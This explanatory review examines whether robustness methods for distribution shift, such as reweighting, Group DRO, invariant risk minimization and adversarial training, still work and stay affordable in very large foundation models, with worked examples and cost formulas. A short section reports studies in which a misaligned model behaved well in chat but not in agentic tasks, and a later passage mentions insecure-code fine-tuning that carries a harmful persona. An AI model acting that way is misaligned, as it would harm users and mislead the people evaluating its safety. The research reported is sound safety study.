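# Do methods for robustness to distribution shift scale to very large foundation models?

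## Distribution shift, the methods built for it, and what scaling means

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model is trained on and the data it is tested or used on. It usually makes models less accurate. Researchers have developed many robustness methods, which are changes to training, fine-tuning or inference meant to reduce this drop in accuracy, and tested most of them on image and text classifiers that are small by present standards. Researchers have since moved to foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. These can have thousands of times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A method that helped a small classifier may not help a model of that size, and even if it does, it may be too expensive to use.

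A medical example shows how large the losses can be. For *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a standard image network to decide whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumor. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the training set has 302,436 patches from three hospitals, and the test set has 85,054 patches from another hospital. The network was right on 93.2% of new patches from the training hospitals, the in-distribution (ID) data, but on only 70.3% of patches from the unseen hospital, the out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Half the patches contain tumor, so guessing would score 50%, and the network lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Differences in how hospitals stain their slides are probably the main cause. The figures are rough, since accuracy varied by 5 or 6 points between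 repeated training runs. The two scores also come from different patches, so some of the gap could be due to harder slides from the unseen hospital.

### Kinds of shift

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the general condition for distribution shift as $P_{tr}(X,Y) \neq P_{te}(X,Y)$, meaning that inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ follow one joint distribution in training and another in testing. No method can handle every shift that meets this condition, because the test data could bear no resemblance to the training data. Every method therefore assumes some particular kind of shift.

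The hospital case is a shift to a new domain. A domain is a source of data, such as a hospital, a camera or a code repository. Domain generalization means training on several domains to do well on one not seen in training.

In other cases every group in the test data also appears in training, and only the proportions change. In one WILDS dataset, the task is to identify toxic online comments, some of which mention a demographic identity. Ordinary training gave 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% on the group where the model did worst. Worst-group accuracy is the usual measure for such problems, because a group that is rare in training may be common where people use the model.

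A model often does poorly on a group because of a spurious correlation, where a feature predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset to study this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network can classify nearly all of the training set correctly from the background alone, but it will then misclassify waterbirds on land.

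Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, put unequal proportions and spurious correlations into one formula. They split an input $x$ into core features $x_{core}$, which really do indicate the label $y$, and attributes $a$, such as the background. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{core} \mid y)}{P(x_{core})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{core})}{P(a \mid x_{core})} \cdot P(y).$$

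They assume that the fraction containing only core features is stable between training and testing. Spurious correlations enter through the fraction containing $a$. If "water" is much more frequent among waterbirds than among birds in general, a water background pushes the prediction towards waterbird. The same fraction also skews predictions when some attributes are rare in training, and $P(y)$ skews them when some labels are rare. An attribute can also be missing from training, which makes the problem look much like that of a new domain.

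Adversarial inputs differ from other shifted inputs because someone alters them to make the model fail. In the standard image version, an algorithm changes each pixel by a tiny amount, in whatever direction raises the model's loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce). *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) counts these changes as synthetic shifts, along with added noise, blur and fog, and contrasts them with natural shifts, which use only unmodified images. Unlike the other shifts, an adversarial shift depends on the model under attack, so two models face different test sets.

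*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) distinguishes shifts in which the test data contain something new from shifts in which they do not. Night photographs are new to a classifier of cats and dogs trained only on daylight photographs. If 90% of the cats in its training data are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, and the test data reverse these proportions, the test data contain nothing new, but the classifier may still do badly. The distinction matters for pre-training because a larger pre-training set may well contain night photographs, but it is much less obvious how it would undo a bias in the fine-tuning data.

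### The methods and their objectives

The main families of methods are these:

- Reweighting counts examples from rare groups more heavily in the training loss, and group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) goes further and minimizes the loss of whichever group is worst off.
- Invariance penalties add a term to the loss that grows when the model's internal features differ between training domains, either in their means and covariances (a method called CORAL) or in the linear classifier that works best on them (invariant risk minimization, IRM).
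- Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, for instance blurred, recolored or blended ones, so that the model sees more variation.
- Adversarial training alters the inputs at each step so as to raise the model's loss, and trains on the altered inputs.
- Robust fine-tuning adapts a pre-trained model while trying to preserve what it already does well, for example by training only the last layer first and the whole network afterwards.
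- Test-time adaptation adjusts the model during use, with the unlabeled inputs that arrive.

All of them compete with ordinary training, which statisticians call empirical risk minimization (ERM). For $n$ training examples, of which $n_g$ belong to group $g$, and a loss $\ell$ that depends on the parameters $\theta$, the objectives of ERM and Group DRO are

$$\hat\theta_{ERM} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \qquad\qquad \hat\theta_{DRO} = \arg\min_\theta \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

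On Waterbirds, the average loss can be far below the worst group's loss. Suppose a network has an average loss of 2.0 on the 56 images of waterbirds on land and 0.05 on all other images (these losses are invented). ERM minimizes the overall average, which is already only about 0.07, so it changes the network little. Group DRO minimizes the worst group's loss, which is 2.0, so it focuses on those 56 images until another group has the highest loss.

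Sagawa and colleagues derive the maximum over groups from the worst case over every possible mixture of the groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, which cannot exceed the largest of them, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on one group. A low value of the Group DRO objective on the test distribution therefore protects against any change in the groups' proportions, but not against a group that nobody listed. The method also requires a group label for each training example, which somebody has to supply. A network large enough to fit every training example exactly drives both the average training loss and the worst-group training loss to nearly zero, which leaves little for Group DRO to correct.

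### Measuring robustness apart from accuracy

A better model tends to be better everywhere. If a new method raises OOD accuracy, it may have made the model more robust or it may just have made it more accurate, and Taori and colleagues proposed effective robustness to tell these apart. They took 78 ordinary models without any robustness method and plotted accuracy on the standard ImageNet test set (a large collection of labeled photographs) against accuracy on a shifted one. On some shifts the points lie almost exactly on a line, after a rescaling of the axes. The line yields a function $\beta$ that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy, and the effective robustness of a model $f$ is whatever it achieves beyond the prediction:

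$$\rho(f) = acc_{OOD}(f) - \beta(acc_{ID}(f)).$$

Suppose ordinary models with 65%, 75% and 85% ID accuracy have 52%, 60% and 68% OOD accuracy. A method raises the middle model's ID accuracy from 75% to 85% and its OOD accuracy from 60% to 71%. That is an 11-point OOD gain, but the trend predicts 68% OOD accuracy for a model with 85% ID accuracy, so effective robustness is 3 points. The other 8 points came with the general improvement. Now suppose another method turns the same original model into one with 65% ID and 56% OOD accuracy. Its effective robustness is higher, at 4 points, but its OOD accuracy is 4 points lower than the original model's. Taori and colleagues therefore also report the change in OOD accuracy, which they call relative robustness, and say a useful method should be positive on both measures.

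The measure's prediction $\beta$ means little where the linear trend is weak, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider only shifts where it is strong. The measure also assumes agreement about which data are in-distribution, which is easy to reach for a classifier trained on ImageNet.

### How far apart the sizes are

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, both standard networks at the time. The WILDS baselines were roughly similar in size. The table lists these models alongside later ones.

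| Model | Year | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | about 25 million |
| BERT (base version) | 2018 | about 110 million |
| Largest model in the ImageNet comparison by Cohen-Wang and colleagues | 2024 | 1 billion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion |

The Kimi models come from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and are useful here because it publishes their sizes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes K3 as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. Other Chinese developers had passed a trillion before K3 came out. DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 each have 1.6 trillion, according to NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that the French company Mistral released the weights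 of a model that size in October 2026.

K3 has about 25,000 times as many parameters as BERT, but the difference in computation is smaller because K3 is a mixture of experts, meaning that only some parts of the network process any given token (a word or piece of a word). K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, about 950 times BERT's total, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*.

The gap in data is even wider. The twelve benchmarks that Yang and colleagues assembled have between 2,276 and 338,134 training examples, while *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports 15.5 trillion training tokens. MultiNLI, the set of sentence pairs on which Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, has 206,175 examples. Assuming a generous 50 tokens per pair, that is about ten million tokens, less than a millionth of K2's training data. This comparison is fair for methods that would have to act during pre-training,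 but it overstates the gap for robust fine-tuning. People often fine-tune very large models on small datasets, and in those cases only the model's size is outside the range where the methods were tested.

### Four meanings of "does not scale"

Saying that a robustness method does not scale can mean four different things, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

A method's cost may grow too fast, even if the method might work perfectly on a very large model. Suppose it multiplies the cost of training by four. This is a nuisance on a run that costs \$500, but it probably rules the method out on a run that costs \$50 million (both figures are invented). Researchers can check much of the claim that a method is too expensive with arithmetic, without an experiment at full size.

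The gain may also shrink with scale, but percentage points can mislead. Suppose, in another invented example, that a method lifts worst-group accuracy from 60% to 76% on a small model and from 95% to 97% on a large one. The gain has fallen from 16 points to 2, but the method removed 40% of the errors both times. A gain can shrink because the method has become less effective, or because ordinary training on a larger model has already fixed most of what the method was meant to fix. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that large-scale pre-training has generally improved OOD robustness, so the second, more favorable explanation is worth considering whenever a gain shrinks.

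A stronger claim is that a large model does worse under shift with the method than without it. This could happen if a penalty that stops a small network from relying on shortcuts also stops a large one from using features that would have helped it. Testing this requires training the same large model with and without the method. It isn't enough to show that a large model with the method beats a small model without it, because the difference could come from size.

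Finally, a robustness method might work at this scale without anyone being able to measure the gain. A foundation model may have seen the test data, or data much like them, during pre-training. Yu and colleagues list this leakage among the open problems of testing. It can also be hard to say what counts as out-of-distribution when the training set has trillions of tokens. And a developer who pays for one enormous training run will rarely pay for a second as a comparison, just to learn what the method contributed.

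### Safe behavior under shift

The same question comes up in AI safety, where a model's good behavior has to persist under distribution shift. Developers train language models to behave safely in a limited set of situations, then let people use them in a far wider range. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat evaluations but not in agentic tasks, where a model takes actions.

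Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that better training methods may not be enough to fix this. They trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignores safety, in settings that included a simulated quadcopter and a language model doing customer-management work. The agents copied both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks they copied the safe teacher considerably worse than the other. For a simple control problem, they also prove that, under certain conditions, the best safe policy changes more sharply from one task to the next than the best unsafe policy, which makes it harder to extrapolate from a limited set of tasks.

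*SIGMA* (2026) found evidence on the other side. Models trained only on single-turn conversations about moral dilemmas behaved more safely in multi-turn agentic tests, but this required the right combination of rewards. Rewarding the model only for following a written specification of good behavior made it more harmful on one of those tests than it had been before training.

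## Theory: why reweighting and invariance penalties can lose their effect in large models

When a network fits every training example exactly, reweighting has as little to correct as Group DRO does, because ten times a near-zero loss is still near zero. But many different parameter settings fit the training data equally well and give different predictions on new data. Since 2017, theorists have studied which of these settings training reaches. For the most common losses, they have found that it doesn't depend on how heavily each example is weighted.

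An interpolating model fits all its training examples, and an over-parameterized model has enough parameters to do so. Both properties depend on the training set. A network with a million parameters is probably over-parameterized on 5,000 images, but a model with a trillion parameters may not be on 15 trillion tokens.

### Where gradient descent ends up

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which computes a score $w \cdot x$ and predicts the label from its sign. For a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, the margin of an example is $m = y(w \cdot x)$, which is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero. The training data are linearly separable if some $w$ classifies every example correctly. Doubling that $w$ doubles every margin and lowers the loss further, so gradient descent keeps making $w$ longer. The length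 of $w$ does not affect the classifier's predictions, so the predictions after long training depend on the direction $w$ settles into.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after $t$ steps

$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ y_i (w \cdot x_i) \geq 1 \text{ for every } i,$$

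where $\rho(t)$ grows much more slowly than $\log t$. The vector $\hat{w}$ is the maximum-margin classifier: among all directions that separate the data, it leaves the most room between the boundary and the nearest examples. The proof assumes separable data, a small fixed step size and a loss that falls off exponentially for large margins, as the logistic loss does.

Example weights lose their effect because an example's gradient shrinks exponentially as its margin grows. An example with a large margin $m$ contributes a gradient of size about $e^{-m}$ to $w$. Giving it weight $q$ changes this to $q e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln q)}$, which has the same effect as reducing its margin by $\ln q$. A weight of 256 is therefore equivalent to reducing the margin by about 5.5. This reduction is large early in training, when margins are around 1, but becomes negligible as margins grow without limit.

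*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a shorter argument for whole-number weights. Giving an example a weight of 9 is the same as putting nine copies of it in the training set. The copies repeat an existing constraint, so $\hat{w}$ does not change. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) works out the formal theory for weighted losses.

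Reweighting therefore changes the path of training but not its end point. Training can approach that end point very slowly, however. In the theorem, the loss shrinks like $1/t$, but the distance to the maximum-margin direction usually shrinks only like $1/\log t$. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The result is also specific to plain gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues point out that adaptive optimizers such as Adam lead to a different end point.

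### A worked example

An invented training set has ten birds, each described by two features, shape and background. Each feature is $+1$ when it points to the bird's true label and $-1$ when it points to the wrong one. Shape is harder to read than background, so it is sometimes $-1$.

| Birds | Number | Shape | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, clear shape | 6 | +1 | +1 |
| Majority, misleading shape | 3 | −1 | +1 |
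| Minority (such as a waterbird on land) | 1 | +1 | −1 |

A small model with only these two features cannot get all ten birds right, because shape and background disagree on four of them and the model has to follow one or the other. Background is right on three of the four, so under ordinary training the model follows background. Giving the minority bird a weight of 9 balances the two groups. Shape then outweighs background nine to three on those four birds, so the model follows shape, which is the intended effect of reweighting.

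Now give the model ten more features, one for each training bird, which equal 1 for that bird and 0 for every other. They stand in for the incidental details by which a large network can recognize a single training image, and they are useless on new birds. The larger model can fit everything. Whatever shape and background leave missing from a bird's margin of 1, its private feature can supply, at the price of a longer $w$. Finding the maximum-margin solution then means minimizing

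$$w_s^2 + w_b^2 + 6(1 - w_s - w_b)^2 + 3(1 + w_s - w_b)^2 + (1 - w_s + w_b)^2,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_b$ are the weights on shape and background. Setting the derivatives to zero gives $11w_s + 2w_b = 4$ and $2w_s + 11w_b = 8$, so $w_s \approx 0.24$ and $w_b \approx 0.68$. The model gets all ten training birds right. For a new waterbird on land with a clear shape, its score is $0.24 - 0.68 = -0.44$, which is wrong. It will get every new majority bird right and every new minority bird wrong.

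The solution favors the background because this requires less memorization. A model that ignores the background must compensate for three misleading shapes, which takes a squared norm of at least 8.5, while a model that ignores shape must compensate for only one bird and can do so with 4.2. The best mixture needs 3.6. Giving the minority bird nine or nine million times the weight does not change these numbers.

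Removing majority birds does change the solution, because it removes constraints. If only the minority bird and one majority bird with a clear shape remain, the solution is $w_s = 2/3$ and $w_b = 0$. The risk of discarding data is that the remaining majority bird may have a misleading shape, in which case both weights are zero and the model has learned nothing that generalizes.

### Evidence from trained networks

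Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the effect of importance weights also fades in real networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell 5,000 cats from 5,000 dogs, with relative class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the network labeled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), there was no clear relation between the weights and that number. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 weightings gave the same label, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the first uses majority votes over nine runs.

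The effect of the weights faded in the same way in BERT models fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases, but the most heavily weighted models took more than 100 epochs to settle. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, and at that stage the weights still mattered. The experiment therefore supports the theory about where training eventually settles, but also shows that ordinary fine-tuning may stop well before that point.

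Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, varied model size while reweighting the groups to count equally. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair color correlates with gender, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. The wide networks that fit all the training data had worst-group errors above 60%, even though their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, they trained a linear classifier on random combinations of features from a fixed, pre-trained network. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 combinations. When there were enough combinations to fit all the training data, the worst-group error was never below 42.4%.

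Under ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every model size, and reweighting lowered it only in small models. The bird example has the same structure as the linear setting in which Sagawa and colleagues prove their main theorem. In that setting, a sufficiently over-parameterized model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, while a small reweighted model can stay below one quarter. The theorem assumes extreme conditions, with at most one training example in 2,001 belonging to a minority group and a spurious feature that is almost free of noise. Simulations with a 10% minority showed a weaker form of the same pattern. When the groups were equal in size, or the spurious feature was much noisier than the core one, larger models did better on the worst group as well.

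Discarding majority examples worked far better than reweighting. A large CelebA network trained on a balanced subset of 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The small reweighted network trained on all the data had almost the same average error. Byrd and Lipton likewise found that subsampling a class shifted their networks' predictions even when weighting that class did not.

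### From fixed weights to Group DRO

Group DRO keeps changing the weights during training, so results for fixed weights don't apply to it. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) closed much of this gap in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, which covers any method that minimizes a weighted average of the example losses, even if the weights change at every step. This class includes ERM, importance weighting and most forms of distributionally robust optimization.

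The argument is easiest to follow for a linear model with squared loss. Each gradient step adds a linear combination of the training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ to the parameters. The example weights affect which combination is added, but the total change stays within the span of the inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, that span contains exactly one change that fits all the labels. Any weighting scheme that drives the training error to zero therefore reaches the same solution as ERM from the same starting point.

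They illustrated this with a 784-parameter linear model trained on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, importance weighting and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They also proved that as a neural network's width grows, the outputs of the reweighted model and the ERM model become arbitrarily close at every test point.

The theorem has three important conditions. The weights must converge to positive limits, as Group DRO's weights did in the six-image experiment. Training must continue indefinitely. The network must be so wide that it behaves almost like a linear model throughout training, and researchers dispute whether this describes the networks used in practice. For classification with logistic loss, the proof without regularization covers only linear models, because a network's parameters would grow without limit and the linear approximation would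 fail.

### Regularization and early stopping

An obvious reply is to stop the model from fitting the training data perfectly. The bird example shows how much this takes. Replace the logistic loss with squared loss, which has the same end point here because all ten margins equal exactly 1, and add a penalty $\mu \|w\|^2$. If bird $i$ has weight $q_i$, then solving for the private features first leaves a choice between shape and background in which the bird counts with an effective weight of

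$$\frac{q_i}{q_i + \mu}.$$

With a tiny penalty, every bird's effective weight is close to 1, whatever its $q_i$. With a large penalty, the effective weight is nearly proportional to $q_i$, as in the small model. The model follows the shape only if the minority bird's effective weight is more than three times a majority bird's. If the minority bird has $q_i = 9$, this requires $\mu > 3$. If $\mu$ is 2 or less, no $q_i$ is large enough. At $\mu = 3$ the mean squared training error is about 0.20, compared with 0 for the interpolating model and 1 for a model that always outputs zero.

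Zhai and colleagues prove a general version for wide networks with squared loss. If the regularized model's training loss still falls below $\epsilon$, its outputs differ from those of unregularized ERM by $O(\sqrt{\epsilon})$. A penalty that still lets the model fit the training data almost perfectly therefore has little effect on robustness.

Strong regularization helps in experiments, but it has drawbacks. Sagawa and colleagues found that it lowered worst-group error in over-parameterized models but raised average error. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) found that avoiding a perfect fit can make linear models and shallow networks more robust, even with noiseless data. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on $\|w\|^2$ restored some of the weights' effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and does not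 penalize large parameters, restored none. They also argued that if the effect of a weight depends on the strength of the penalty, a weight of 9 no longer has a definite meaning, and practitioners have no principled way to choose the weight and the penalty together.

Early stopping has the same difficulty, but with the stopping time instead of the penalty. It works because reweighting has its effect early in training, a phase that *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models for over-parameterized networks. Choosing a good stopping time requires validation data in which the rare groups appear and are labeled. Zhai and colleagues add that early stopping has helped on some easy tasks, but published comparisons on real applications found no significant improvement over ERM even when early stopping was used.

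### Losses with heavier tails

The other reply is to change the loss. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that convergence to the maximum-margin solution depends on how fast the loss falls off, and that it fails for losses with heavy enough tails. Wang and colleagues turned this into a remedy. They use a loss that behaves like $1/m^\alpha$ for large margins. With $\alpha = 1$, doubling all margins halves every example's loss, so the ratio between two examples' losses stays the same and a weight keeps its force however long training lasts. For a linear model, the direction of $w$ now converges to

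$$\hat\theta_\alpha = \arg\min_{\|\theta\|=1} \sum_i \frac{q_i}{(y_i\, \theta \cdot x_i)^\alpha} \ \text{ subject to } \ y_i\,\theta \cdot x_i > 0 \text{ for every } i,$$

which does contain the weights $q_i$. In the bird example with $\alpha = 1$, the large model follows the shape once the minority bird's weight exceeds 27. The usual balancing weight of 9 is too small.

Wang and colleagues found the same need for extreme weights in a more general setting, where one class is $\tau$ times as common as the other in training and equally common in testing. Their guarantee requires a weight of about $\tau^3$ on the rare class, rather than the textbook $\tau$. With that weight, the test error can go to zero as the data and the dimension grow, whereas the maximum-margin classifier's error stays above one eighth when the imbalance is severe. The theorem covers linear models on well-separated clusters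 in very high dimension.

They also trained neural networks past the point where they fit the training data perfectly, using images of cats and dogs at a ratio of 10:1 and a CelebA sample of 3,255 photographs, only 33 of them from the smallest group. With reweighting, the heavy-tailed loss beat cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers and language models, which has an exponential tail) by up to 9 points of test accuracy. Stopping training early for both losses removed much of the difference, and the heavy-tailed loss was then significantly better only on cats and dogs. It performed about as well as other losses designed for imbalanced data, though on cats and dogs it was 2 points behind the best of them after that loss was carefully tuned.

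Reweighting can lose its effect when an over-parameterized model is trained for a long time on a loss with an exponential tail, but over-parameterization alone does not cause this. The evidence that a different loss fixes the problem comes from small image datasets.

### Fine-tuning and pre-training are different cases

The interpolation argument applies best to fine-tuning a very large model on a small dataset for many epochs. A model with a trillion parameters could easily memorize the sentence pairs of MultiNLI. Reweighting the pairs, or applying Group DRO to them, would then have less and less effect as training continued. How much this hurts in practice depends on when training stops, and the BERT experiment suggests that the example weights still have some influence after the usual few epochs.

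Fine-tuning starts from a pre-trained model, which matters because in Zhai and colleagues' result for squared loss, the final model depends on the starting point as well as the training examples. Suppose the large model in the bird example starts with a weight above 4 on shape and none on background because pre-training taught it to recognize shapes. With squared loss, it ends up following the shape whether or not anyone reweights the birds. Zhai and colleagues therefore name pre-training on large datasets as one promising way forward. With logistic loss, a linear model's starting point stops mattering in the limit, but training approaches that limit so slowly that we can probably infer little from it about a short fine-tuning run.

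Reweighting still has an effect in pre-training when the developer passes through the data only once. Each loss is then computed on text that the model has not yet been trained on, and it cannot approach zero because nobody can predict every next word of unseen text. The model therefore never reaches the regime in which all margins grow without limit. It has to trade errors on some kinds of text against errors on others, as the small bird model did, and the weights affect that trade. Soudry and colleagues also treat single-pass training as a separate case from training to convergence. The argument that weights lose their effect could still apply to some extent where developers repeat a small source many times, since the model may come to fit that source almost perfectly.

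This removes one reason to expect reweighting to fail in pre-training, but it doesn't establish that reweighting helps. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) tested reweighting on models that learn a task from examples in their input. Reweighting the pre-training tasks to spread them more evenly brought small improvements on linear regression when the shift was large. On another family of problems, it had practically no benefit for one distribution of tasks and a visible benefit for another, mainly under large shifts. These problems are synthetic and very different from web text.

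*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies a strong model that learns from a weaker model's labels. It assumes that the weak model has more labeled examples than its pre-trained features have dimensions, so it cannot fit them all. Part of the weak model's error then comes from label noise, and another part grows with the square of the difference in group mix between the fine-tuning data and the test data. The second part vanishes if the mixes match. Balancing the data should therefore work in this regime even if the underlying network is enormous, because the effect depends on the number of features that fine-tuning can use.

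*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines a correlation between a fine-tuning task $T$ and an unwanted trait $S$ as spurious if the two were independent in the broad pre-training data. For example, fine-tuning examples of insecure code may also share a harmful persona. The fine-tuning loss splits roughly into a part for predicting $T$ and a part for predicting $S$ given $T$. The less probability the pre-trained model assigns to $S$, the larger the gradient from the second part. Safety training can increase this gradient by making harmful personas less probable. Reweighting helps little if every example has $S$, because there are no examples without it to upweight.

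### How many environments invariance needs

Invariance penalties have a different weakness. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), for example, in practice minimizes

$$\frac{1}{E} \sum_{e=1}^{E} \left[ R_e(\Phi, \beta) + \lambda \, \| \nabla_\beta R_e(\Phi, \beta) \|^2 \right],$$

where $R_e$ is the average loss in the $e$-th of $E$ training environments (domains, such as hospitals), $\beta$ is the classifier on top of the internal features $\Phi$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient term is zero when no small change to $\beta$ would improve matters in that environment. The hope is that a feature whose relation to the label varies between hospitals will violate this condition, so that training drops it.

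The penalty can fail to exclude combinations of such features. For example, staining hue and slide brightness might both correlate with tumors, averaging 2 and 1 on tumor patches in one hospital and 1 and 3 in another. On healthy patches the averages have the opposite sign, and the noise is the same everywhere. Neither feature is stable, but twice the hue plus the brightness averages 5 on tumor patches in both hospitals, so a single classifier on that sum is optimal in both and the penalty does not exclude it. In a new hospital with averages of −2 and 1, the sum averages −3, and the classifier does worse than chance. A third training hospital with averages of 1 and 1 would have exposed the problem, since the sum there averages 3 instead of 5.

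*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves the general rule. Suppose there are $E$ training environments, the observed input is a linear mixture of all features, and $d_e$ of those features are unstable, meaning their relation to the label varies between environments. If $E > d_e$, IRM recovers the intended solution, apart from degenerate cases. If $E \leq d_e$, another solution uses the unstable features, satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training loss than the intended one. The three training hospitals in the WILDS tumor dataset would be enough for at most two unstable features. More patches from the same hospitals would not help, because the proof assumes unlimited data from each environment.

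For non-linear models, even a large number of environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the intended one on nearly all training data and has a penalty that is exponentially small in $d_e$. In environments far enough from those seen in training, it behaves like ordinary ERM, and it can be wrong almost every time where the unstable correlations reverse. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and is nearly optimal under IRM's objective, but not that gradient descent would find it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple case in which IRM prefers an invariant predictor that generalizes worse than another.

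Interpolation also weakens invariance penalties. A model that fits every example has almost no loss in any environment, so the gradient in the penalty is also close to zero, whichever features the model uses. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) shows that interpolation can prevent a model from becoming invariant, and recommends imposing the invariance condition on data held out from the first stage of training.

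Applying IRM to a foundation model would also require dividing the training data into suitable environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which studies IRM for text classification, constructs its environments so that the strength of each spurious correlation differs between them, because the method depends on that variation. A web corpus has many sources, which might supply enough environments for the linear condition, but it also has many incidental features, which raise the number needed. In the non-linear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that generalization is guaranteed only if the training environments roughly cover the test environments. With coverage that broad, they expect ordinary ERM to do just as well.

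## What robustness methods cost in compute and memory

A robustness method that works in a large model may still need too much compute or memory to be practical. The usual estimate, from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), is that training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ floating-point operations (FLOPs, single additions or multiplications).

In the forward pass, where the model computes its predictions, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the pass takes $2ND$ operations. The backward pass computes two kinds of gradient. Weight gradients determine how the parameters change, and input gradients carry the error from each layer back to the one before it. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from the online guide How To Scale Your Model, derives $2ND$ operations for each kind, so the backward pass requires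 $4ND$. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the same split. In a mixture-of-experts model such as Kimi K3, $N$ counts only the parameters that process a given token.

### What each family adds

Adversarial training usually finds its altered inputs by projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes $K$ small steps in the direction that raises the loss. Each step needs a forward pass and the input gradients. It needs no weight gradients, because the weights stay fixed during the attack. One step per example therefore adds $4ND$, and the cost relative to ERM is

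$$\frac{6ND + K \cdot 4ND}{6ND} = 1 + \frac{2K}{3}.$$

Ten steps make training about 7.7 times as expensive.

Papers often quote a multiplier of $K+1$ instead, which would be 11. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) derive it in *Adversarial Training for Free!* by counting each attack step as a full forward and backward pass. That is correct for code that computes the weight gradients at every step and discards them. In their timings on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ordinary training took 780 minutes and seven-step adversarial training took 5,418. The ratio is 6.9, which falls between the 5.7 given by the earlier formula and the 8 given by $K+1$.

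The lower formula also underestimates compute for very long texts. Attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, includes work that grows with the length of the text and involves no weights, so an attack step must run the full backward pass for that work. How To Scale Your Model estimates that for a large model this work matches the rest of the computation at about 64,000 tokens. At that length, training with ten attack steps would take about 9.3 times as much compute as ordinary training.

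Group DRO with known groups adds almost no compute, since it only reweights losses that training computes anyway. But in language models, a high loss may just mean that a kind of text is hard to predict. Some methods therefore train an ordinary reference model first, then concentrate on the groups where the main model's loss exceeds the reference model's by the most. A reference model of equal size takes $6ND$ FLOPs to train and $2ND$ to run on the training data, which brings the total to $14ND$, or 2.3 times ERM. *DoReMi* (2023) reduces the extra compute to 8% of the main run's by using much smaller models.

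Other methods require more than one training run. A two-stage method may train an ordinary model to find the examples it gets wrong, then train a second model that gives them more weight. An ensemble of five models takes five times as much compute to train and run as a single model. Averaging the weights of five fine-tuned models repeats only the fine-tuning, and the resulting single model takes no more compute to run than any one of them.

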